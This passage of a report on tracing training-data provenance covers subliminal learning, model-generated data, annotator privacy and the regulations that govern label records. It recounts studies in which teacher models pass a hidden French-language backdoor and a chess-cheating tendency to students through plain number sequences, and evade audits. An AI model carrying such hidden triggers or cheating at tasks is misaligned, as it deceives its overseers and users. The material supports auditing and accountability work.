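In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) compared small models whose origins differed in known ways. They found that a shared base model makes subliminal learning much stronger but isn't strictly necessary. A run counted as a success if the student gave the target animal a higher probability than did any of the control students, which had trained on numbers from an unbiased model.

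| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median rise in probability among successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

The medians leave out the unsuccessful runs, so the typical effect between unrelated models is even smaller. The models were also small, most with 160 million parameters.

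### From favourite animals to backdoors

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) passed on behaviour more worrying than a preference for cats from teacher models to students. They trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Students trained on about 90,000 of its number sequences answered 23.5% of such prompts in French, and never did so on other prompts. They also steered a teacher to cheat at a computer chess game. Students trained on that teacher's numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

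In both experiments, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next number, which contain more information than the numbers alone. A student that saw only the numbers needed a dataset of 4.5 million sequences to pick up the French backdoor, and the backdoor rate peaked at 17.0% before falling to 8.5%. Dubiński and colleagues do not claim that the effect matters in commercial training. They found no transfer when they tried to pass a letter-counting skill from a Qwen model to a Nemotron model.

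A model can even pass on a trait by selecting data that it didn't write. In logit-linear selection, which Feng and colleagues also tested, researchers start with an existing preference dataset. For each pair, they calculate how much an owl-loving prompt shifts a model towards the answer already marked as better, A, over the other answer, B:

w = [log P(A | owl prompt) − log P(B | owl prompt)] − [log P(A) − log P(B)]

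They then train a student model only on the pairs with the highest w. The student can develop a preference for owls even though nobody changed an answer or a label. A full record should therefore name any model that selected or filtered the examples and include the prompt it was given.

### What inspection can miss

Radiologists can re-read an X-ray and find that its label is wrong, but a list of numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for cats contains no wrong label. Even if an attribution method ranked the right lists first, reading them would probably not reveal the cause.

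Removing the obvious words does not always help either. Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, excluded a company's name from the training signal. The student's average probability of producing that name still rose to 40%, because the teacher's probabilities for related words carried the preference. A tendency to agree with false statements also passed on at about 63% of the teacher's strength, and four kinds of audit missed it. Madl concludes that, for such behaviour, the provenance of the training process is more useful than any check of the finished model.

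Inspection catches some cases. Feng and colleagues cite follow-up work on phantom transfer, in which a teacher model writes ordinary answers instead of numbers. People and model judges could often spot subtle traces of the teacher's preference in those answers.

Investigators can test data that looks innocent if they have a record of the model that generated it, but the record has to include the system prompt. In the owl experiment, the teacher and an unbiased copy have identical parameters, so the model's name alone would not distinguish them. Investigators could regenerate the data without the suspect prompt, train a second student on it and compare the two students. Dubiński and colleagues used a similar control for letter counting. A student trained on answers from a teacher that was good at counting reached 44.1% accuracy, compared with 26.6% for a student trained with the same settings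 on the unmodified model's answers to the same 11,000 questions.

### Are machine labels easier to trace than human ones?

Labels made by a model are in some ways easier to trace than labels made by a person. Annotator A-0217 may have left the job and forgotten the X-ray, but a developer can store a labelling model and run it again. If the model takes one second per image, it could relabel all 200,000 X-rays under a corrected instruction in a little over two days. Comparing the two sets would show which labels the old instruction had affected. The developer can also keep a full log of prompts and settings without recording anything about an annotator's private life.

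Developers already benefit from such records. When some reasoning in a public dataset turned out to be incomplete, the Olmo team regenerated it with the original model and almost the same settings. It could do so only because it knew which model and settings had produced the original reasoning. NVIDIA has released the reward model it used as a grader for Nemotron 3 Ultra (*Nemotron 3 Ultra*, 2026), so outsiders can score answers with it.

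This advantage depends on keeping the exact model. If the developer used a model over the internet, the company that runs it may later change or withdraw it, and the developer could then no longer repeat the work from a logged name alone. Many models also choose their words partly at random, so the log should include the random seed or, more simply, every original output.

Reproducing a label doesn't make it correct. A machine annotator can repeat one mistake across the whole dataset, whereas the careless person in the X-ray case labelled only 500 images. The machine's mistake may be easier to find afterwards, but it can do far more harm before anyone finds it.

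### Models trained on one another's output

A model that generates labels also learned from data, so a trace may have to continue into its training. *Tracing the Roots* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to read the documentation of 83 popular post-training datasets and follow their sources back, which led to 430 datasets connected by 971 links. Datasets can inherit faults through these links. For example, Caco-1.3M contained 38% of the questions in the mathematics test Omni-Math, although its creators had not added the test themselves. Because the method relies on documentation, it misses links that nobody recorded.

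Models from different developers can be trained on output from the same earlier models. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports training on an NVIDIA dataset, Nemotron-Pretraining-SFT-v1, that Qwen3 and DeepSeek models helped generate. The same dataset makes up about 7% of the training mix in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026). Subliminal transfer from Qwen3 or DeepSeek would probably be weak if the new models started from unrelated parameters, but both could still pick up ordinary errors in the text.

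NVIDIA's terms for the dataset extend the Qwen and DeepSeek licence conditions to models that developers train on it and distribute. A similar clause could require each developer to pass on its records of prompts and model versions.

Without such records, the text itself may offer few clues. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes removing "identity leaks", presumably passages where the generating model reveals what it is. The Olmo team removed mentions of other developers. Such cleaning stops a new model from claiming to be DeepSeek, but it also removes the easiest evidence of where the data came from. Pang and colleagues describe methods that compare a text with candidate models afterwards, but these give only probabilities. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) tries to trace a student model's output to the upstream models behind it.

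Investigators may correctly identify the model that made a label and still not find the source of the fault. If they trace a faulty Olmo 3 answer to QwQ-32B, they can download that model and test it. But Alibaba has not published the model's training data, so they could not find out which examples caused the fault or whether a person labelled them.

A developer's own documentation can also fail to name the model used for a dataset. The Nemotron 3 Ultra model card lists the model as "Unknown" for four of five private datasets from other companies, and as "Undisclosed" for eight of nine of NVIDIA's own private datasets. Some of the "Unknown" datasets may not involve a model at all. NVIDIA can presumably fill in the undisclosed entries if a court or regulator requires it to. Investigators would have to ask the supplier about the unknown ones, and the supplier may not have kept a record either.

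## Can annotators be traceable without being exposed?

A lasting record of who made each label can harm annotators, whereas a developer can keep a labelling model's prompts and settings for decades without harming anyone. Investigators in the X-ray case need a record that still links A-0217 to a real person years later. Someone else could use that record to keep the person off future projects, punish them for complaining about their instructions, or blame them for a rule they didn't write. Platforms that want to be certain who is doing the labelling also have a reason to watch their workers closely.

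### The Outlier complaints

According to noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026), the Austrian privacy group filed five complaints against Scale AI on 27 October 2026 under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It filed two in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands. *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that noyb represents one Outlier worker in each complaint. Scale AI has no main office in the EU, so no single regulator leads the case, and the four regulators could reach different conclusions.

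The complaints allege that outside companies' trackers ran on workers' devices during tasks. The Dutch complaint relies on a record of a worker's network traffic from 22 May 2026, which shows connections to LinkedIn, Google, the analytics service Fullstory and others, according to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026). The French complaint alleges that Fullstory logged cursor movements and keyboard input. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report, gives a figure of up to 19 trackers. DiPLab, a research group that worked with noyb, found that the resulting file could be replayed as a video of a whole work session.

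A traffic record is good evidence that data left the worker's browser. It doesn't show whether the worker had agreed to this or what the recipients did with the data, so regulators would also need Scale AI's own records.

The complaints also allege that workers repeatedly had to send identity documents and videos of their faces to a verification company, Persona, without explanation. Four workers reportedly asked for copies of their data between December 2025 and May 2026 and got no answer. The GDPR normally allows one month for a reply, or three in complex cases, and even the latest request was about five months old when noyb filed the complaints.

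Scale AI called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate". It told Reuters that it discloses its practices and requires consent, and that its tools verify identity, prevent fraud, protect clients' secrets and ensure correct pay. The trade in rented accounts shows that fraud is a real problem, but that doesn't explain why LinkedIn would need the data.

Popular AI reported that no regulator had found any wrongdoing by 3 November. *EDPB Decision Opens Floodgates to Activist Driven Complaints*, by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, describes how Belgium's regulator accused noyb of abusing the right to complain in earlier cases about cookie banners, partly because noyb had sought out a person to complain for. That objection looks weaker here, since the complainants worked on the platform.

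### Would all this monitoring help a trace?

Outlier has a separate screen-monitoring tool for some projects. According to a notice dated 19 August 2026, which Popular AI examined, the tool captures the screen about once a minute and sometimes records video. Scale AI deletes ordinary captures after seven days unless it selects them for an investigation, and can keep video for 90 days, with some exceptions.

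If the X-ray vendor had used the same tool, a capture every 60 seconds would have had about a 15% chance of showing the image, because A-0217 read it in nine seconds. The incident report came about nine months later, when the vendor would normally have deleted both the captures and any video. A-0217 would have lost privacy without giving the investigators any evidence. The annotator's code, the instruction version, the tool settings and the reading time would have been far more useful, and the labelling tool can store those without capturing anyone's screen.

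Screen monitoring is better suited to catching fraud as it happens. But Outlier's notice also allows the company to suspend accounts or withhold pay based on automated detections, in severe cases after a single screen capture. Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung warns that constant surveillance damages workers' trust, motivation and mental health, which is unlikely to improve their labels.

### What privacy law requires

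A record stays under the GDPR when a code replaces the name. The Law Society of Ireland's *Gen AI drives surge in data complaints* explains that pseudonymised data remains personal data where someone could use separately held information to reconnect it to a person. The test covers all the means someone is reasonably likely to use to do this, taking their cost into account. Personal opinions are also personal data, whatever their content, so a preference between two chatbot answers may be personal data along with the code beside it.

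A company needs a lawful basis for using such data. Consent is one possible basis, but people must give it freely, which is doubtful if they would lose paid work by refusing. Another is "legitimate interests", which requires a company to show that it needs the data for a genuine purpose and that the worker's rights don't outweigh that need. Scale AI emphasised consent in its public reply, but its screen-monitoring notice relies on legitimate interests. Workers can refuse the tool and stay on Outlier, but they can't do paid sessions on projects that require it.

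The GDPR prohibits using biometric data to identify someone unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent, so a vendor cannot rely on legitimate interests alone. A vendor that wants valid consent should probably offer another way to prove identity, such as a video call with staff.

Face data need not be kept for long. Persona promises in its *Controller Privacy Policy* to delete facial geometry once a check is complete. But Outlier's checks probably fall under Persona's *Processor Privacy Policy* (2026), which covers checks run for business customers and refers people to the customer's own privacy terms. Outlier's terms allow it to keep verification data for up to two years after a worker's last interaction.

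A two-year limit may keep face scans for too long, and it deletes names that investigators might still need. If A-0217 stopped work in June 2024, a vendor with Outlier's limit would have to delete the identity data by June 2026, even though the hospital might use the model until 2034. The GDPR sets no fixed number of years, but it requires companies to collect only the personal data they need for a stated purpose (data minimisation) and to keep it only as long as that purpose requires (storage limitation).

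A developer could argue that it may need to investigate serious failures for as long as the model is in use. A critic could reply that most of the 400 annotators will never be relevant to an investigation, so a ten-year register of their names is excessive. It's uncertain how a regulator would weigh these arguments. A developer would have a better case if it deleted face data immediately, kept the coded labels while the model was in use, and reviewed every couple of years whether it still needed the names. Workers can also ask a company to erase their data, although it can refuse if it needs the data for legal claims or to meet a legal duty.

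The right of access matters for fairness as well as privacy. With a copy of the record, A-0217 would not have to rely on memory to point out that version 2.3 of the instructions required the label "normal". But by noyb's count, companies did not properly answer 83.5% of access requests.

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 regulates work organised through online platforms, and *Data Laws at Work* (2025) discusses its rules as a model that other countries may copy. A human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. The directive also bans platforms from identifying a worker by searching a database of stored faces, though they can still check a face against that worker's own photograph. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Many annotators work outside the EU, and GIZ's *Invisible Workers Visible Harms* (2026) describes a workforce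 concentrated in the Global South, where legal safeguards are weak. Their protection may depend on what the developer writes into its contract.

### Keeping the name with a custodian

The contract could put an independent custodian in charge of the link between codes and names. The process might work like this:

1. The vendor checks a worker's identity before the first task, then sends the custodian the worker's name and contact details in encrypted form. The custodian assigns the worker a random number.
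2. The custodian uses that number to create a different code for each client. Only the code goes into the dataset.
3. A written agreement sets the conditions for opening an entry. In the X-ray case, it might require that a patient suffered serious harm, that radiologists found the label wrong without knowing what it was, and that the other records don't explain the mistake.
4. If the request meets those conditions, the custodian first passes the investigators' questions to the annotator. The investigators see the answers but not the name. They often need A-0217 only as a witness, so this may be enough.
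5. Investigators receive the name only for a stronger reason, such as evidence of sabotage or a court order.
6. The custodian records every request in a tamper-evident log, including the ones it refuses, with the reason and the person who asked.
7. The custodian notifies the worker before disclosing the name. If early notice would let a suspected saboteur destroy evidence, it can wait, but only for a fixed time.
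8. The worker can see the evidence and contest the finding before someone independent of both the vendor and the developer. In the meantime, the vendor may not withhold pay or suspend the account because of the disputed label.

The last step has to allow workers to act together, because few could afford to contest a finding alone. The Dutch research group SOMO cites a 2024 report that one platform used by Google made workers give up their right to collective legal action.

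The code must not be a plain hash of the worker's email address. Anyone with a leaked list of contractors, such as the one Mercor may have lost, could hash every address on it and look for matches. The custodian should use a keyed hash F instead:

code = F(k, worker's number, client)

Nobody without the secret key k can reproduce the codes. Since each client sees a different code for the same annotator, two developers can't compare codes to blacklist the same person. If a developer buys two readings of an X-ray from different vendors that share a custodian, the custodian can check whether one person made both, without giving a name.

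To stop the custodian from opening entries alone, the parties can split the key that decrypts the names. In a simple version, the key is a number s, and a random number a defines a line:

y = s + a·x

The custodian, a workers' organisation and a notary each receive one point on the line, at x = 1, 2 and 3. Two points determine a line, so any two of the three parties can together calculate the key, s. If s = 1,234 and the slope a = 166, the first two points have y-values of 1,400 and 1,566, and 2 × 1,400 − 1,566 gives 1,234. Real systems do this arithmetic with remainders after division by a very large prime number, so that one point alone reveals nothing about the key.

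The design cannot hide workers' names from the vendor, because the vendor pays the workers. Codes protect A-0217 from the developer, other clients and anyone who steals the dataset. The only protection against retaliation by the vendor is the right to contest.

### Proving a qualification without a name

With a verified credential, a professional body signs a digital statement that the holder of a certain key is a qualified radiographer. The annotator uses the key to prove that the credential is theirs, and the platform checks the body's signature. Some versions let the annotator reveal one fact and hide everything else, including their name. These versions can also produce a code that stays the same within each platform but differs between platforms.

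For everyday quality control, this is better than custody because nobody needs a central list of names. It also makes the "radiographer" entry in a label's record more reliable, because the professional body confirms it instead of the vendor. But if a patient dies, investigators may know only that some qualified radiographer read the image, and have no way to question that person.

Neither approach proves who did the work. If A-0217's owner rented out the account, the custodian would name the owner, and the credential would show the owner's training. A key stored on the owner's phone makes lending harder, but a relative in the same home could still use it. Location checks are easy to evade. AlgorithmWatch quotes an advertisement, aimed at people who want task accounts, that offers free training and "proxies", which can disguise a user's location.

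Occasional face checks would catch many renters without constant tracking. If the vendor checks a random 2% of sessions against the owner's photograph, the chance of catching a renter within 100 sessions is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

This assumes that the owner isn't available to pass the check. The vendor could record only "match" or "no match" and delete the image. Credentials help with a different kind of fraud, where one person runs several accounts. If each credential produces only one code per platform, the platform can detect a second account with the same credential without searching a database of faces.

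If the vendor goes bankrupt, the custodian still has the encrypted names. If the custodian fails too, the other two key holders can decrypt the names, as long as someone else has a copy of the list. A credential doesn't depend on the vendor. Investigators can check the old proof if somebody has kept both it and the professional body's public key, but they can't contact the annotator.

Both methods can expose annotators who belong to small groups. Suppose the X-ray dataset gives each annotator's company, qualification and country. Three companies, four qualifications and ten countries make 120 possible combinations. Even if 400 annotators were spread across these at random, about 14 would be the only person with their combination. Adding gender and five age bands would raise that number to about 287. The developer could keep such details out of the dataset and ask the custodian for them when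 necessary. With a credential, annotators could prove only that they are qualified to read chest X-rays, which is true of more people than a specific job title.

Timestamps can also identify an annotator. A supervisor at subcontractor B with an old rota could probably work out who was reading X-rays at 14:02 on a Saturday in May. The copy most people use could give only the week and the nine-second reading time, while the custodian keeps the exact timestamp.

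Combining credentials with a custodian seems best for a high-stakes system. Credentials would show that annotators are qualified in everyday work, and the custodian would hold their names and disclose one only after a rare failure that justifies it. A developer of a film recommendation system could reasonably do without the custodian.

### Should anyone blame the annotator?

The case for individual accountability is strongest for sabotage and repeated mistakes. In the chatbot evaluation described earlier, all 54 clearly wrong choices came from the same seven workers, and nobody could have seen that pattern in a dataset without worker codes. Annotators who don't expect their labels to be traced also have less reason to be careful or to refuse a bribe.

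Most of this argument supports codes more than names. A vendor can find the seven workers, re-read their labels, and retrain or remove the workers without telling its client who they are. Names matter more if a saboteur returns under a new account or has committed a crime. But names may not deter saboteurs much as long as gold questions rarely catch careful ones, and someone working on a rented account has little to fear from a register that lists the account's owner.

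Critics argue that blame belongs with the companies that design the work. Tech Policy Press' *Data work is too secretive* describes Brazilians who, without adequate training, checked facts for Meta through the vendor Appen on complex subjects such as politics and severe floods. If they approved a false claim, the record would include their code but not the people who assigned inadequately trained staff to the work.

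Scale AI told SOMO that contributors "choose when and how much they work", which would make an error seem more like the individual's responsibility. Thomas Le Bonniec, who studied Outlier for DiPLab, disputes this. According to Bot Mutiny, he told Reuters that people work when the platform has tasks for them. In interviews, workers also described bonuses of $100 to $200 for finishing 200 tasks within a day. Someone who slept for eight hours and worked the other sixteen would have less than five minutes per task. Whoever set that bonus probably affected more labels than any one annotator did.

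The critics are right about the X-ray case, where all ten collapsed lungs that A-0217 missed were ones annotators had been told to ignore. Their argument is weaker when one person makes mistakes that colleagues with the same instructions, pay and time don't, and it doesn't excuse someone who took money to mislabel images. Similarly, European aviation law (Regulation 376/2014) protects staff who report safety incidents from punishment by their employer, except in cases of wilful misconduct or very serious negligence.

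A rule like that would also encourage annotators to report bad instructions and their own mistakes, which they are unlikely to do if every admission counts against them. The custodian's records could also show which managers approved each batch's instructions, set its time limit and decided to buy only one reading per image. Investigators could then question the person who approved version 2.3 under the same conditions as A-0217.

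## What do current laws and standards require?

To trace the X-ray failure, investigators need to know where each image came from, what labelling method the annotators followed, who made each label and which model was trained on it. The main laws in the EU and the United States cover the first two in general terms, but none clearly requires a record of who made each label. A Chinese standard calls for one, but it is voluntary and covers only generative AI. None of the main AI laws requires a developer to appoint a custodian for annotators' names, and most of the records that would clear A-0217 may also be optional, like the hashes and signatures that the NSA recommends.

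### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

The EU AI Act puts its most detailed duties on "high-risk" systems. Examples in the European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, include software that sorts job applications, credit scoring, and AI safety components in products such as surgical robots. AI medical devices generally count as high-risk if EU device law requires an outside body to assess them before sale, so the X-ray model very probably would be high-risk.

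Article 10 of the Act covers training data. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, requires developers of high-risk systems to have data management practices that cover "data collection processes and the origin of data" and preparation steps "such as annotation, labelling, cleaning". The data must be "sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors".

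Article 10 doesn't mention individual annotators. The X-ray developer could describe its labelling process, check the average quality of the labels and probably comply without knowing who had labelled any particular image. Average quality would look good because the subcontractor's instruction affected few of the images. A regulator might still object that the developer had failed to look for gaps in the data, as the article also requires.

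Developers must describe their data in technical documentation. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the required contents, which include, where relevant, the provenance and main characteristics of the training datasets, how the developer obtained and selected the data, and "labelling procedures (e.g. for supervised learning)". For the X-ray model, it might be enough to write that radiographers labelled each image once under written instructions. The rules on testing are stricter than those on labelling, which don't require a signature. Test reports must be "dated and signed by the responsible persons", so a named person is accountable for the tests.

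The documentation also links the model to its data, because it must describe the datasets used in training. It might therefore mention the chest X-ray collection. But a "general description" need not give a version number, and investigators would need to know that the model was trained on version 4, not the corrected version 5.

Developers must keep this documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market, according to *Article 18* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, an unofficial copy of the text. The article also covers documents about the developer's quality management system, but not the datasets or logs of individual labels. Article 17 requires the quality system to include procedures for labelling and data retention, but the developer decides how long to keep the data. If a system went on sale in September 2028, the developer would have to keep the description of its labelling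 until September 2038, but could delete the labels years earlier.

Article 74 of the EU AI Act lets regulators ask to see training data, but this doesn't help if the developer no longer has it. The Act also requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and developers must keep any logs they control for at least six months. These logs record what the system did in use, so they could show that it missed a collapsed lung but not who had labelled similar images in the training data.

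Article 25 of the Act requires a developer to have a written agreement with any vendor that supplies "tools, services, components, or processes" used in a high-risk system. Labelling could count as a service, but the Act doesn't say so. The agreement only has to provide what the developer needs to comply with the Act. Since the Act doesn't require annotator codes, the vendor may not have to supply them.

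### Why the EU duties start later than planned

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties, which were due to begin in August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, including medical devices. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the same dates.

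One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. Regulators presume that a developer who follows a "harmonised" standard meets the matching requirements of the Act. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. As of October 2026, they had published one such standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. Developers therefore can't yet be sure how much detail about labelling regulators will expect. A future standard could call for annotator codes, though Article 10 doesn't require them.

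A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin has to comply only if its developer significantly changes the design afterwards. The model in the X-ray case finished training in August 2024, so it would probably be exempt. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change, so it might matter whether the hospital counts as a public authority.

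The European Union also relaxed some of the duties. Small and medium-sized companies, and some slightly larger ones, can use a simplified documentation form. The Commission can limit a requirement where a product law already protects people equally well. This power might one day affect medical devices.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has only gained time. Raposo objects that the Act regulates too much, but the delay also makes failures harder to trace. Annotators are now labelling images for medical systems that will go on sale before August 2028, and developers who don't record who made those labels can't easily find out later.

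### The public summary for general-purpose models

Developers of general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have a separate duty to publish a summary of the content they used for training, whereas the documentation for high-risk systems is for regulators. These developers must also prepare more detailed technical documentation, which isn't public but can be requested by the EU's AI Office.

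The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain. The summary covers every stage of training, including fine-tuning, but mostly in broad terms. For text, a developer chooses one of three size ranges, and the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. A developer would therefore report the same range for a model trained on 2 billion tokens as for one trained on 9 trillion.

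Developers must give more detail about public sources. They have to list each public dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type, and the websites that supplied the most content, normally the top 10% of those they collected from. The summary doesn't have to give the exact mix of sources or identify individual works.

The template puts human labels under "Other sources of data", along with offline material and digitised documents, and requires only a "narrative description". A developer could probably meet this requirement by writing that contractors had compared chatbot answers for helpfulness, without disclosing the vendor, the instructions or the number of contractors.

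The rules for machine-made data are slightly more specific. A developer that trains its model on another model's output must name the other model if it is a general-purpose model available on the market, and describe it otherwise. But this part of the template excludes the use of AI "to clean or enrich data", such as writing descriptions of images. A developer could therefore leave a program that labels existing images out of this part, even if the program made a systematic mistake.

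The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers of older models have until 2 August 2027. If they can't find some of the information, or finding it would take disproportionate effort, they can state and justify the gap. This is realistic, but it means some provenance information may never be recovered.

Developers were slow to comply. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched exhaustively and found only five summaries published by 12 January 2026, more than five months after the duty began. They noted that many major developers had released updated models without a summary. These findings may be out of date, because they predate 2 August 2026, when the AI Office gained the power to enforce the rule (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*,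 2026). A developer that breaks the rule now risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### California's AB 2013

California has a similar law, AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data that covers twelve topics, including the datasets' sources or owners, whether the datasets contain personal or copyrighted material, how the developer cleaned them, and whether the developer used synthetic data. The law doesn't cover the X-ray model because the model classifies images and doesn't generate content.

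If a dataset has labels, AB 2013 requires the developer's summary to describe the types used. "Preference rankings and safety ratings" would probably be enough. A vendor might appear in the summary as the source or owner of a dataset, but the developer doesn't have to say who labeled the data or what instructions they followed.

Orr (2026) describes early compliance as "broad and vague" in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*. OpenAI's summary, for example, lists public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and human-labelled and user data. Such a list would hardly have helped an outsider investigate the April 2025 GPT-4o update, because it would have shown that OpenAI trains on data from users but not that the company had added a new reward signal based on their thumbs-up ratings.

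The AI company xAI challenged the law in court, arguing that it would violate the US Constitution by forcing the company to reveal trade secrets and make statements against its will. A federal court in California ruled against xAI in March 2026, and the company is appealing, according to Orr. xAI's arguments concern publication, so even if it wins, they would be much weaker against a law that required developers to keep label records privately and show them only to accident investigators.

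### What a list of ingredients leaves out

Orr thinks more detailed summaries would not solve the problem, because they would show what is in a dataset but not why it is there. People improvise many decisions when they build a dataset, but the documentation they write afterwards makes the process look orderly, so readers can't see that those decisions could have been different. For example, several AI companies run their own web crawlers, but outsiders don't know how the crawlers choose which pages to collect first. Orr adds that companies reveal very little about how they obtain, label and evaluate the rest of their data.

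The X-ray case supports this criticism. The developer could truthfully report how many images and annotators it had used, but nobody could tell from those numbers that one subcontractor's instructions excluded collapsed lungs with a blurred edge, or why the developer paid for only one reading per image.

But an account of the decisions would not be enough for a trace either. If the developer published the reasoning behind version 2.3 of the instructions, investigators would know why some labels were wrong, but not which ones. To identify those labels, they would need a record for each label, which would be too detailed for a public summary and could expose annotators. The Commission also designed the EU summary largely to help people such as copyright holders exercise their rights, and a list of websites is useful to them, so it's a little unfair to judge the summary as an investigation tool.

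### China's annotation standard

China regulates labelling more directly. Its binding 2023 interim measures on generative AI services require developers to write clear labelling rules, check samples of the labels and train their annotators. Regulators can also ask developers to explain their labelling rules and the sources of their training data.

The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity technology—Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025), or GB/T 45674-2025, gives much more detail. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, so companies don't have to follow it unless a law or contract requires it. It took effect on 1 November 2025. Its drafters included Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, several universities and two police research centres.

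The standard is written for whoever organises the labelling, whether the developer or a vendor. Clients and outside auditors can also use it to check the work. It covers fine-tuning examples and preference data, and divides labels into "functional" labels, which train a model to do a task, and "safety" labels, which train it to respond safely.

Labelling platforms must log what users do in enough detail to trace how the data was processed. An auditor checks that each entry gives the time, the operator and the action. The auditor also performs some typical actions on the platform and checks whether the log records them correctly. This test is sensible because a company could have a good written policy but a log that doesn't work.

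The standard also separates four roles:

- An executor makes the label.
- A reviewer checks it. Nobody may be both executor and reviewer on the same task.
- An arbitrator decides when several executors disagree, and keeps a record of the decision.
- A supervisor checks samples of everyone's work and records any security problems.

Before starting work, annotators must pass a test on the labelling rules, the tools and the relevant law. The organiser must keep the test records and a record of how it assigned the tasks. When the labelling rules change substantially, annotators must retrain and retake the test. In a case like the X-ray one, the training material could be useful evidence of what annotators were taught about each new version.

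The most useful requirement for tracing is that the organiser must record, for each corrected label, the original annotator, the person who corrected it, both versions of the label and both times. Someone must then review the correction. If radiologist R-031 changed A-0217's "normal" to "collapsed lung", the organiser would have to keep both labels, with who entered each and when, and could not simply overwrite the first.

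The standard refers only to "information" about the annotator, so a pseudonymous identifier might be enough. It doesn't set conditions for revealing the name behind an identifier or give annotators a right to contest a finding.

Safety labels have stricter checks. At least one reviewer must approve each label, and if more than 5% of the safety labels in a batch fail, the organiser must discard the batch. If 5% or fewer fail, the organiser can correct the bad labels and keep the batch.

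The 5% limit is a reasonable defence against careless work, but it would probably miss the problems that are hardest to trace. It counts only mistakes that reviewers notice, and a reviewer who followed the sharp-edge rule would approve the label "normal" on every blurred image of a collapsed lung. Even if the reviewers had caught all 250 wrong labels among the 10,000 portable images, the failure rate would have been 2.5%, half the limit. A saboteur who altered 1% of a batch would not exceed the limit either.

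The Chinese standard sets no retention period for any of these records, so an organiser could apparently delete its logs soon after delivering the labels and still comply. It also doesn't require anyone to record which model was trained on a label. Its required records would fill about six of the 14 fields in the sample X-ray record: the annotator, their qualification, the time, the original label, the reviews and the corrections. They wouldn't necessarily include the version of the instructions, because the organiser needs written rules but doesn't have to attach a version number to each label.

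The standard also covers machine annotators only briefly. Its definition of annotation includes automatic labelling, and tools based on generative AI must comply with the relevant laws, but it doesn't call for a record of the model version or the prompt.

"Safety" has a broader meaning in this standard than in most Western discussions of AI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated an earlier draft. Its translation, *Cybersecurity Technology*, notes that the term covered censorship as well as physical safety and disinformation. Content that criticised Communist Party rule or showed China in an unflattering light counted as unsafe. The final version takes its list of risks from a companion standard, GB/T 45654-2025, whose first category is content that violates core socialist values.

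The standard recommends that at least 3% of all labels be safety labels, with at least 200 for each main risk. The correction records could therefore show which annotators had accepted political criticism that a reviewer later rejected. Such records can clear a radiographer who followed a bad instruction, but they could also get another annotator into trouble for a political opinion.

### Who set the reference diagnoses?

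The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews software that reads X-rays before companies can sell it. To test the software, a company compares the software's answers with reference diagnoses, which the company treats as correct. If those diagnoses are wrong, the test results are misleading, so the FDA has long been interested in who made the diagnoses.

In its guidance on testing computer-assisted detection devices, first issued in 2012, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks companies to explain whether each diagnosis came from another test, later examinations or the judgement of clinicians. If clinicians made the diagnosis, the company should report how many took part, their qualifications and experience, the instructions they received and what they knew about the patient. It should also explain how it combined their answers and dealt with disagreements. The guidance isn't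 binding, but the FDA is likely to question a company that ignores it.

These details are closer to what investigators need than anything in Article 10, but they concern the test images. A company could have three experienced radiologists read its 500 test images and have a vendor label its 200,000 training images. If the test set included enough blurred cases, testing would show that the model missed them, but not why.

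The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance for AI-enabled devices also covers training data. The agency asks developers to describe the annotators' expertise, the training and instructions they received, and how developers checked their work and settled disagreements. If the X-ray developer had submitted version 2.3 of the instructions, an FDA reviewer might have noticed the sharp-edge rule before any hospital used the model, which would have been better than tracing the error after a death.

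The FDA still expects device makers to describe annotators only as a group. "Radiographers with at least five years' experience" could be an adequate description, but nobody could use it to identify an individual annotator such as A-0217. The agency's quality rules require device makers to keep records for at least the device's expected lifetime, and no less than two years after its release. Whether those records include every training label probably depends on how the company has defined them.

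### What happens when an injured patient sues?

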